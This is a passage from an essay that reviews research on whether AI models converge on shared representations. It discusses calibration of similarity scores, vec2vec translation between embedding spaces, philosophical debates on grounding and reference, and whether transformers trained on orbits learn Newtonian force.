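Neighbour scores ignore everything outside an item's neighbourhood, but other measures compare the whole arrangement. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the averages from each model's kernel, or table of similarities between items, and then calculates how closely the two tables correspond. A high CKA requires the models' similarities to match for distant items as well as close ones. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred neighbour scores partly because the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

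Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is through width, the number of coordinates in a vector. If two models give n items unrelated random vectors, with d_A coordinates in one model and d_B in the other, the expected squared size of the table of covariances between them is d_A d_B/(n − 1), which grows with both widths. This growth inflates CKA but not the neighbour score, because the neighbour score's chance level, k/(n − 1), depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of items.

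Depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers report the best match between layers. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 40 layers give 1,600, and with more pairs the best score will be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random partner, recalculated the score, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and repeated this many times. They then took a threshold t that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

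(s − t) / (1 − t),

where s is the original score, or 0 if s is below t. Perfect agreement still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as in 2024. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For another measure of the overall arrangement, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour scores it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between items or the arrangement as a whole.

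Shi and colleagues do not think the loss of the CKA trend is conclusive. The calibration threshold for the best match over many layers depends on the layers that score highest by chance, which may not be the layers that match best. The threshold can therefore rise faster than the score. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the calibrated score falls even though the original score rises.

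They found this pattern in some families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models. A correlation of 1 means that larger models always scored higher.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

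When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. This weakens the case against global convergence but is not strong evidence for it. They had only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. On LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. When they prepared the vectors by a different standard method, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed for both CKA and the neighbour score. Because the result depends so much on these choices, it is hard to read as a discovery about reality.

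Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right to me. Shuffling is still a sound way to test whether two models match better than chance, but it is less suited to testing whether large models match better than small ones, because the correction changes with model size.

### Which items are connected and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had already objected to the contrast between local and global agreement for a different reason. Neighbour scores are local and depend only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on the size of each similarity. Either of these differences could explain why the two measures give different results.

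You and colleagues therefore wanted a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the smallest total length. For the five pictures, the image model's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. The language model's tree links dog to cat, cat to wolf, wolf to bus and bus to car. The trees share two of their four links, wolf to cat and car to bus, so the score is 0.5.

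After calibration, the overlap between trees was above chance in all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then put the lengths of links in both models on a common scale and reduced the credit for a shared link according to how much its length differed between them. At one moderate setting, a 10% difference cut the credit to about 0.39, and the neighbour and tree scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. As they made the requirement stricter, the advantage of larger models also faded. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

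The distance result fits what Gröger and colleagues found. The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks, because every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. In the example with five items, both shared links join nearest neighbours, while the links between the animals and the vehicles differ. The remaining links still overlapped more than chance in at least 93% of pairs of models, so the models agree to some extent beyond close neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

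### From agreement to accuracy

Image and language models agree on broad categories well beyond chance, and the question for premise 2 is what we can infer from this agreement. The writer Alexander Macris drew an ambitious conclusion from it in *Münchhausen's TriLLMa* (2025), on the blog Contemplations on the Tree of Woe. The title refers to the Münchhausen trilemma, an old sceptical argument that every attempt to justify a belief ends in a circle, an infinite regress or an arbitrary assumption.

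Macris answers it with five axioms that he considers impossible to refute. Four are that whatever is, is; that nothing can both be and not be; that everything must either be or not be; and that existence exists. The fifth, his "Axiom of Evidence", is that the evidence of the senses is not entirely unreliable. He argues that anyone who denies this must rely on the senses to do so, for instance by pointing out that a straw looks bent in water.

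To get from these axioms to beliefs about the world, Macris adopts foundherentism, the philosopher Susan Haack's theory that experience and mutual support jointly justify beliefs. Its analogy is a crossword, in which a clue gives some reason to write down an answer, and crossing answers give further reason if they fit. Macris regards a model's training data as its senses, and argues that different models could not converge if those data were mere noise. He sees the correspondence between their representations as coherence, citing vec2vec, a method for translating between the embedding spaces of different models. Each new task or dataset works like another clue, leaving fewer ways to fill in the grid. He concludes that convergence empirically confirms foundherentism.

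The argument does support the modest claim that the data contain some shared signal. If photographs and captions had nothing in common, items would not have similar neighbours in image and language models. But "not entirely unreliable" is a very low standard, and Macris himself points out that it leaves open how much of the evidence is reliable.

Macris's comparison with a crossword fails to account for coherence. Crossword answers can be wrong and can contradict each other where they cross, but a neighbour score compares arrangements of items, which are not claims. Macris also argues that models obey the law of non-contradiction because computers run on definite zeros and ones. A commenter on the essay objected that neural networks work with graded values and contain plenty of contradictions. The objection seems correct, since ChatGPT 3.5 gave contradictory classifications of national flags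 even though its hardware kept zeros and ones distinct.

A further difficulty affects the hypothesis as well as the essay. Extra clues help only if they are not copies of one another, and the same is true of witnesses. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 80% of the time. One witness who affirms it raises the odds to 4 to 1. A second, independent witness raises them to 16 to 1. If the second merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the odds are

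(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 6 to 1,

which is much closer to having one witness than two.

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, and nearly all are transformers. So if they all place *phlogiston* near *combustion*, their agreement adds little to the evidence from any one of them. Huh and colleagues mention other shared influences: many researchers want to build systems that think like people, and computer hardware favours certain designs. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. If so, models trained on the same mistaken texts would converge on the mistake.

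Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a more precise account of what the models share and how it depends on the data. They suggest that a model's vector for an item is roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes, plus noise. A dog's attributes might include being an animal, being furry and being a pet. An item's attributes would be the same for every model, but their vectors and weights would differ. In support, they extracted such attributes with sparse autoencoders and found that these often matched better across image and text models than the original vectors did.

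This is encouraging for premise 1, because attributes carry more information than closeness alone. The result about word frequency is less encouraging for premise 2. In a comparison of language models with text-embedding models on common English words, alignment was consistently higher for more frequent words. The pattern suggested that noise falls with the square root of frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise. One would expect this if models learn better from more examples. But frequency does not distinguish well-observed animals from popular inventions, and people write about dragons far more often than about most species of beetle.

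Agreement between DINOv2 and a language model is better evidence, since one learned from images and the other from text. Simple copying of data cannot explain the agreement, so it counts against the view that a model's geometry reflects only the habits of writers. The images and text are still not fully independent, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. Koepke and colleagues compare the two types of data to the Umwelten of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world, for example, consists largely of heat. Photographs and captions, however, both come from the human perceptual world.

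### Colours, drawings and brains

Comparing a model's representations with something other than another model can reduce this dependence. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used only these counts to arrange the colours in three dimensions. They separately arranged 20 colours using a language model's vectors for sentences such as "This color is red". Both arrangements roughly resembled a standard colour space designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people.

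Word co-occurrence and pixel co-occurrence lead to much the same arrangement of colours, as the derivation predicts. However, Huh and colleagues rotated and rescaled the arrangements to fit the colour space and then compared them by eye. Colour is also an unusually favourable case because a few dimensions describe it almost completely. The colour space used as the standard depends on human vision, so it gives two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths the same position if they look identical to a person.

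Huh and colleagues also describe work by Sharma and colleagues, who asked language models trained only on text to write programs that draw pictures. Other networks learned decent visual representations from these pictures. Drawing is a more demanding test than finding similar neighbours, because a program that draws a bicycle has to specify where the wheels go. The result suggests that text contains a fair amount of information about how things look. Both tests still fall well short of showing what Huh and colleagues call a world model, which would capture the probabilities of whole sequences of events and so support predictions about them.

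Brains are a useful comparison because they do not learn from web pages. Huh and colleagues review studies that found substantial similarities between vision networks and the visual system, and suggest that both have the same task of extracting structure from images. They also report that a network's training data strongly affect how well it matches a brain. Macris describes a 2025 study in which Du and colleagues collected millions of judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out. From these they derived 66 dimensions that describe 1,854 objects. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being an animal or being flat. The dimensions corresponded well to activity in human brain regions that respond to objects and scenes.

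A language model's similarity to the human brain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Vision networks trained without labels avoid much of this problem. Comparing models with brains also raises the same measurement problems as comparing models with each other. Gröger and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of measure changed which models appeared most similar to the brain, and in which methods that fit many dimensions inflated the scores.

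Brains can be wrong too. If someone could have recorded a chemist's brain activity in 1770 while he thought about burning metal, it might have matched a model trained on his writings fairly well, including in how it represented phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

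## Translating between embedding spaces, and whether structure alone refers to the world

The comparisons between models so far relied on known pairs, such as a picture and its caption. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without such pairs, using two collections of vectors that have no text in common. This bears on premise 3, which says that a model whose geometry comes from the world has an ontology that is about the world, because it shows how much of the translation can be learned from the shape of the spaces alone.

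### Lining up two spaces by their shape

Suppose two models each represent the same four texts as points on a circle. One model puts them at 0°, 10°, 40° and 100°, the other at 50°, 60°, 90° and 150°, and nobody knows which point stands for which text. Turning the first set by 50° lays it exactly over the second, and no other turn does, because the gaps between neighbouring points all differ. Anyone can therefore pair the points without having seen the texts. If both models had put their points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the shape would be too regular to determine the pairing, because four different turns would fit equally well.

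Most of the models that Jha and colleagues studied use 768 numbers per text, and the two collections never contain the same text. vec2vec therefore learns the translation with neural networks. A vector x from model 1 goes through three steps:

1. An input adapter, A_1, converts x into a vector in a latent space that both models share.
2. A common network, T, processes that vector.
3. An output adapter, B_2, converts the result into a vector in model 2's space.

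The translation is F_1(x) = B_2(T(A_1(x))). Its counterpart, F_2(y) = B_1(T(A_2(y))), translates from model 2 to model 1.

Without pairs, nobody can tell the networks what the correct translation of x would have been. Training instead minimises a sum of indirect penalties, or losses:

- The adversarial loss compares whole collections. Separate networks, the discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space, so that vectors from both models end up in the same region.
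- The reconstruction loss grows if a vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own model's space comes out changed.
- The cycle-consistency loss grows if a vector that goes to the other model's space and back comes out changed. It is the average of ‖F_2(F_1(x)) − x‖², plus the same quantity for vectors that start in model 2.
- The vector space preservation loss keeps the dot products among translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

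These conditions do not guarantee the right answer. Suppose the correct rotation for the evenly spaced points is 0°. A rotation of 90° would also satisfy every condition, because the two sets would still coincide, rotating back would restore the original, and the angles between points would not change.

Jha and colleagues had to combine the losses to make vec2vec work. For one pair of models, it matched 91% of texts correctly, but almost none when they left out any one of cycle consistency, vector space preservation or the latent-space discriminators. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

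### What survives translation

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target space was the right one. When the two models were built on different base networks, the nearest candidate was right for 82% to 100% of passages. Without translation, it was almost never right. In one of the better cases, translating from IBM's Granite to Google's GTR, the right vector had an average rank of 1.19, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing.

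The paper also reports cosines of up to 0.92 between a translation and the correct vector, but these are weaker evidence. Vec2vec's translations from Granite to a model called GTE reached a cosine of 0.87 and matched 95% of passages. A standard matching method, which had the candidate vectors in advance, reached 0.85 but matched almost none. GTE's vectors presumably lie so close together that even a wrong vector has a high cosine with the correct one.

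The translators also worked to some extent on text unlike their training data. For all but one pair of models, they found the right tweet among 800 at least 80% of the time. On hospital records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% when they translated between models with different base networks.

Jha and colleagues were mainly concerned with security. Companies store documents as vectors, and the researchers tested whether someone who stole only the vectors could learn what the documents were about. They translated vectors into the space of a model they could query, then compared them with that model's vectors for possible labels. For tweets, the nearest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the target model's own vectors. Hospital records had 2,673 possible disease descriptions. When the two models were built on different base networks, at least one of the ten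 nearest descriptions applied to the patient in 9% to 36% of cases, compared with 76% to 100% for someone who had the right model.

They also used an existing tool to turn translated vectors back into text. For the best pairs of models, another language model judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. An email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

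This is substantial evidence that different text models organise language in similar ways, down to details that identify individual passages. It is less clear why. Both sets of training passages came from the same English collection, so their topics occurred in similar proportions. Aligning the two spaces may have depended partly on those similar proportions.

### A map between two models and a map to the world

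Someone who already knew English had to read the recovered phrase about expenses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language at all and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, never to a thing. Harnad asked how symbols that a system handles purely by their shapes can mean anything to the system itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about vectors, which a network handles purely by their numerical values.

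vec2vec in effect adds a Korean–Korean dictionary and a way to align the two by their patterns of cross-references. This would be a great help to anyone who reads Korean. A learner who reads neither language could match thousands of entries correctly and still not know that any of them concerned dogs.

The underlying problem long predates neural networks. Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that empirical knowledge in physics concerns only the structure of the world, the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

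The image model from the earlier example shows why. It put *dog* at 0°, *wolf* at 10° and *car* at 80°. Suppose somebody claims that the world contains three things that stand in some relation with exactly this pattern of distances. Dogs, wolves and cars may fit, if the relation is how much they differ. But a teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower fit too:

| Angle between the vectors | Intended things | Substitutes |
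|---|---|---|
| 10° | dog and wolf | teapot and Moon |
| 70° | wolf and car | Moon and Eiffel Tower |
| 80° | dog and car | teapot and Eiffel Tower |

One can define "T-distance" as whatever relation holds between the substitutes in the table to the degree shown. In logic a relation is just such a list, so T-distance exists if the three objects do. The claim is therefore true of any three things, and we learn from it only that the world contains at least three. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes Newman's general theorem that some system of relations among the members of any collection has any given structure, provided the collection has the right number of members. Observation can then discover only how many things there are.

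The same holds for embeddings. If "the geometry matches the world" means only that some relation in the world has the same pattern, the claim is true of every embedding space, including a random one. A second model with the same geometry does not help, because the teapot, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower match it too.

Anyone who calls T-distance an artificial relation and difference between animals a real one has to specify which relations count, and that is knowledge of something besides structure. Newman considered this distinction between real and artificial relations. Readers have generally taken Russell's letter to him of 24 April 1928 as a concession, although Landini's *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

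Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that Newman's objection does not apply to language models, because the measure of distance in an embedding space is fixed and nobody can redefine cosine to produce a match. This is correct about the model's side, and it explains why vec2vec's success was not guaranteed. Both measures were fixed in advance, so the shapes could have failed to match. But Newman's objection relies on the freedom to choose a relation among things in the world, and fixing the model's measure does not remove that freedom. Removing it requires an independent measure of how the things themselves are related. Such a measure exists for colours, at least for how different they look to people, but not for most of what language models represent.

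Søgaard says a model has weak referential semantics when its states line up with some other representation of the world, such as image vectors or brain recordings, and strong referential semantics when they refer to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind. Part of that evidence is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from separately trained models without any example translations. He thinks this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to each other, but the aligned Chinese and Korean dictionaries suggest that it is possible. It requires only that the words of both languages have similar patterns of relations. A shared world is a likely explanation for this similarity, but that supports premise 2 rather than premise 3.

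### Causes, functions and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations among representations do not connect them to the world. They list four common uses of "grounding" that share this defect: linking words to sensory representations, linking words to other words, establishing common ground in a conversation, and linking words to a database. A model needs referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about. They take two conditions for it from philosophical theories of mental representation.

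One condition for reference is that a state carries information about a thing through a causal link, as smoke does about fire. Language models receive only text, but people who dealt with the world wrote that text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this indirect link meets the condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others.

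The other condition is that the state has the function of carrying that information, which makes error possible. Certain cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges. When an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they fail at that function. The width of a tree ring carries information about rainfall but cannot misrepresent it, because no process selected tree rings to carry that information.

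A language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways it could acquire functions that concern the world. The simpler is fine-tuning for factual accuracy. Judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes such answers more likely. Internal states that help the model get facts right persist for that reason, so tracking those facts becomes their function.

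However, judges reward answers that match their beliefs. A panel of chemists in 1770 would have preferred answers that mentioned phlogiston. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that grounding does not require accuracy, and that a model trained on those judgments could be wrong about burning, as the chemists were. But we could also describe the model's states as tracking the judges' opinions very successfully, and nothing in the training determines which description is right.

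In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) show that what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem also affects claims about converging models. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and never be mistaken. The pattern of causes is the same either way. Two models that both confuse the horse with a dog would align perfectly, so their agreement cannot show which of the two contents they share. Landau and Keren conclude that convergence is compatible with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

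Landau and Keren suggest determining a state's content by examining what the rest of the system does with it. If activity in the "dog" state leads to throwing a stick, and throwing sticks succeeds with dogs and fails with horses, that is some reason to say the state is about dogs. They therefore want researchers to trace which components use a state and for which task, not just compare activations.

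Othello-GPT comes closest to such a case, and it is Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example of how pre-training alone could give states a function. Researchers trained this transformer only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. They found directions in its internal vectors for whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed a square from the opponent's to the current player's inside the model, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This shows that the model used these states to predict legal moves.

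Coelho Mollo and Millière say games are a favourable case because their rules fix what counts as a piece, a position and a legal move. Newman's objection also has little force here, because two matches with the same sequence of positions are the same game of Othello whether the pieces are wooden discs or pixels, so there is only structure to get right. A dog, by contrast, is more than its place in a structure, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to ground states only in limited domains.

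Their view implies that if two models have exactly the same parameters, but one acquired them through training and the other through an accident of random initialisation, only the trained model's states refer to anything. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this. Søgaard considers a related case, in which fine-tuning happens to change nothing in a model. If only fine-tuned chatbots can refer, the original model and its identical fine-tuned copy differ in whether they understand language, and so do all later copies of each. He finds this absurd. He thinks internal structure and external history both contribute to reference, with colour words depending more on structure and proper names more on history.

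Neither Coelho Mollo and Millière's account nor Søgaard's supports inferring from geometry alone that a model has an ontology about the world, and this matters more for premise 3 than their disagreement does. The accidental twin has the same embeddings, distances and neighbours as the trained model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, no measurement of the geometry could reveal which of the two has such an ontology. On Søgaard's account, geometry reveals part of the answer.

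### Borrowing reference from a community

Perhaps a model can refer because it uses words that already refer. Mandelkern and Linzen defend this idea, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) adapt a case from them in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she still says something false about him, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model does the same when it learns from that community's texts.

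This account of names is attractive and requires very little of the model, which also limits how much it can support the argument from embeddings. Lucy refers to Peano although her whole conception of him is wrong, so a model could refer to Peano even if its vector for him had entirely the wrong neighbours. On this account, the word's history explains the reference, and the geometry contributes nothing. Likewise, a model that borrowed the word *phlogiston* from eighteenth-century chemists would fail to refer to anything, as they did.

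Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model can borrow a word's reference. They cite Saul Kripke, who held that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference, because borrowing requires an intention to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to be part of the linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models lack it.

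Hattiangadi and Schoubye think more specific intentions are often necessary. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention, rather than the most convenient interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. In their view a language model has no such intentions, so its outputs are strictly meaningless.

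They argue partly from how models process text, saying that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true of the starting vector, but attention then changes it, much as it moved *bank* towards *river* in *river bank*. The vector used to predict the next word can therefore differ between the two senses. Their better argument is that any set of vectors can be interpreted in countless ways, and that the same kind of network could process amino acids or a user's browsing history. This is close to Newman's objection, and information about context does not resolve it.

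Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that, even if their conclusion is right, people can still learn from chatbots. People also learn from thermometers, which don't need to mean anything to give a reading. The conclusion would be a bigger problem for an agent that is supposed to check its own claims, because a claim without content cannot turn out to be false.

### Signs that point

In *Peirce and Generative AI*, the philosopher Catherine Legg instead locates the gap in the kinds of sign that a language model has. She uses the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between icons, symbols and indices. An icon, such as a map, represents something by sharing its structure. A symbol, such as the word "city", represents by convention. An index, such as a pointing finger or the yellow glow a bushfire causes in the sky, has a direct connection with its object.

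Legg's example is a naturalist who finds an unfamiliar bright pink beetle and names it *Lamprima roseata*. The naming is an index because the beetle is present. Descriptions of its colour and behaviour follow. Other people then find more specimens, which show that some of the early descriptions need correction. Over time the name comes to stand for a body of tested generalisations. A model trained on the resulting papers learns detailed associations among the words. In Legg's view, it has symbols but no indices, so it cannot discover its errors by encountering a beetle.

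Legg also thinks that language models lack icons, in particular a grasp of logical form. The evidence for this is weak. It includes an early ChatGPT conversation in which the chatbot reported Romeo's suicide and then could not tell whether he dies in the play, but such lapses show little about later models. The argument about indices does not depend on how well a model reasons.

Most people, like a model, have no direct connection with uranium. But a person who doubts what a textbook says about it can ask a physicist, who can measure a sample, and may change their mind as a result. A model whose training has ended and which receives only text that a user types has no comparable way to check. The uranium example therefore does not fully answer Legg. Inherited words may be enough for reference, but they don't let a speaker correct claims by checking them against the object, which is what matters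 to a truth-seeker.

### Images, sensors and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. An image enters a network as more numbers, so connecting the vector for *dog* to the vector for a picture of a dog connects two representations without connecting either to a dog. Their example is CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. If a caption called a mule a horse, matching it to the picture of the mule would have counted as correct. They therefore doubt that this training gave CLIP's states the function of tracking mules or horses.

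vec2vec can sometimes translate CLIP's vectors for text, but unevenly. It matched 72% of passages from CLIP to Granite and 35% in the other direction, and with GTE it matched almost none either way. Jha and colleagues treat this as a preliminary result.

Images nevertheless impose a constraint that text does not, because the dog in front of a camera causes the pattern of light in the photograph, whatever anybody later writes about it. If image vectors and word vectors match, then unlike T-distance, the relations among the images were not made up to fit the words. A match still leaves open whether the states are about dogs or about how dogs look. Landau and Keren note that the animal, the light it reflects and the image on a retina all lie on the same causal path. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends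 to every causal theory of perception.

A live sensor lets a system look again. A photograph in a training set was once directly connected to some dog, but the trained model cannot return to that dog to check anything. A robot that represents a paper as lying on the table can reach for it, and if somebody has moved the paper, the robot's hand closes on nothing. That failure depends on where the paper is, not on what anyone wrote about it. Landau and Keren describe a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea on which this kind of feedback matters most. On this theory, a system that learns from its successes and failures can acquire states with content, even if it began as an accidental duplicate with no history.

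How much a tool contributes to grounding depends on what it gives the model access to. A database search returns more text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the database's own entries need grounding too. A tool that reads a thermometer in a particular room returns a number that depends on that room. The model receives "21" as a token in both cases, and nothing in the token distinguishes a measurement from a number in a novel. But with the thermometer, the agent can predict that the reading will fall when a window opens, have the window opened, and check the reading again. If the reading stays at 21 and this affects neither the agent's next step nor its later training, the thermometer has only given it more text.

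## Whether a shared ontology is too weak a standard for intelligence

Suppose that a model divides the world into much the same things as people do, and that its categories really are about the world. Premise 4 holds that an agent with such a model has the basis it needs for seeking truth. The main objection is that this asks too little of the agent. The version given here is a reconstruction, because its parts come from different writers and none of them seems to hold the whole:

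- A shared ontology is cheap. A dictionary covers most of the kinds of things that people talk about, and a library's database keeps track of books, authors and borrowers. Neither is intelligent.
- A shared ontology is silent about error. A dogmatist who ignores all contrary evidence can have exactly the same categories as a careful inquirer.
- A shared ontology may be unnecessary. An intelligent being might divide the world differently from us and still find out a great deal about it.

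Sharing our ontology is not sufficient for intelligence if that standard is too easy to meet and fails to address error. It may not be necessary either, because an intelligence could use different categories.

### Tycho and Kepler

The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler joined him in Prague in 1600 and kept working from his measurements after Tycho died the next year. Both men believed that the same bodies existed, including the Sun, the Moon, the Earth and Mars, and they trusted the same records of where these bodies had appeared. Yet Tycho held that the Sun orbits a stationary Earth while the other planets orbit the Sun. Kepler held that the Earth orbits the Sun too, and he later concluded that the orbits are ellipses.

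The list of bodies and the table of positions don't establish which of them was right about the Earth. The direction in which Mars appears depends only on its position relative to the Earth, and one can describe the same relative motions with either the Earth or the Sun at rest.

The data did distinguish between possible shapes for the orbits. Kepler's best model of Mars with a circular orbit was wrong by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the apparent width of the Moon. He thought Tycho's measurements were more accurate than that, so he gave up the model. A dogmatist with the same categories and the same data could have blamed the measurements and kept the circle.

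Tycho and Kepler agreed about which individual bodies exist, but Kepler classified the Earth as a planet and Tycho did not. This makes the example slightly less tidy. It also complicates premise 4, because Kepler's classification depended on his astronomical theory, and he did not have the better ontology before he had the better theory.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays at its last position.

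Newton's mechanics explains such orbits by a force between the Sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The masses, relative positions and relative velocities together make up the state of the system, which determines how it will move.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had discovered this structure would use it when learning something new from a few examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state. When the network extrapolated, it often gave different answers for orbits in very similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different ones.

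They also fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance, so moving a planet further from its sun would not change the force. A simple method with access to the true state led to the correct law in all five samples, which shows that the task was feasible.

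Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most results were poor, although the models had surely read Newton's law many times. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise that the law applied. That would be a failure of inquiry, which a model could make even if it had all the right concepts.

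Two later papers dispute how much the orbit network's failure shows. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly chosen starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit looked like a few fuzzy clouds in the network's embedding space. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

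Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. To see why this matters, let x_i be the planet's position at step i, Δt the time between steps and a the acceleration due to gravity. For short steps,

x_(i+1) ≈ 2x_i − x_(i−1) + a(x_i) Δt².

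The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A network that receives only the last two positions almost has to compute something like the last term, but one that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Linear probes on the two networks gave this picture. The scores are R², and 1 means that the probe recovered the quantity exactly.

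| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a transformer can represent the force, despite the 2025 result. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and the network with the longer window made better long-range predictions. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have kept the network that used ellipses. The Sun's pull was also the same in every simulated system, so the experiment did not test whether a network can discover how force depends on mass.

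Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the later layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. A linear probe on the unaltered network recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

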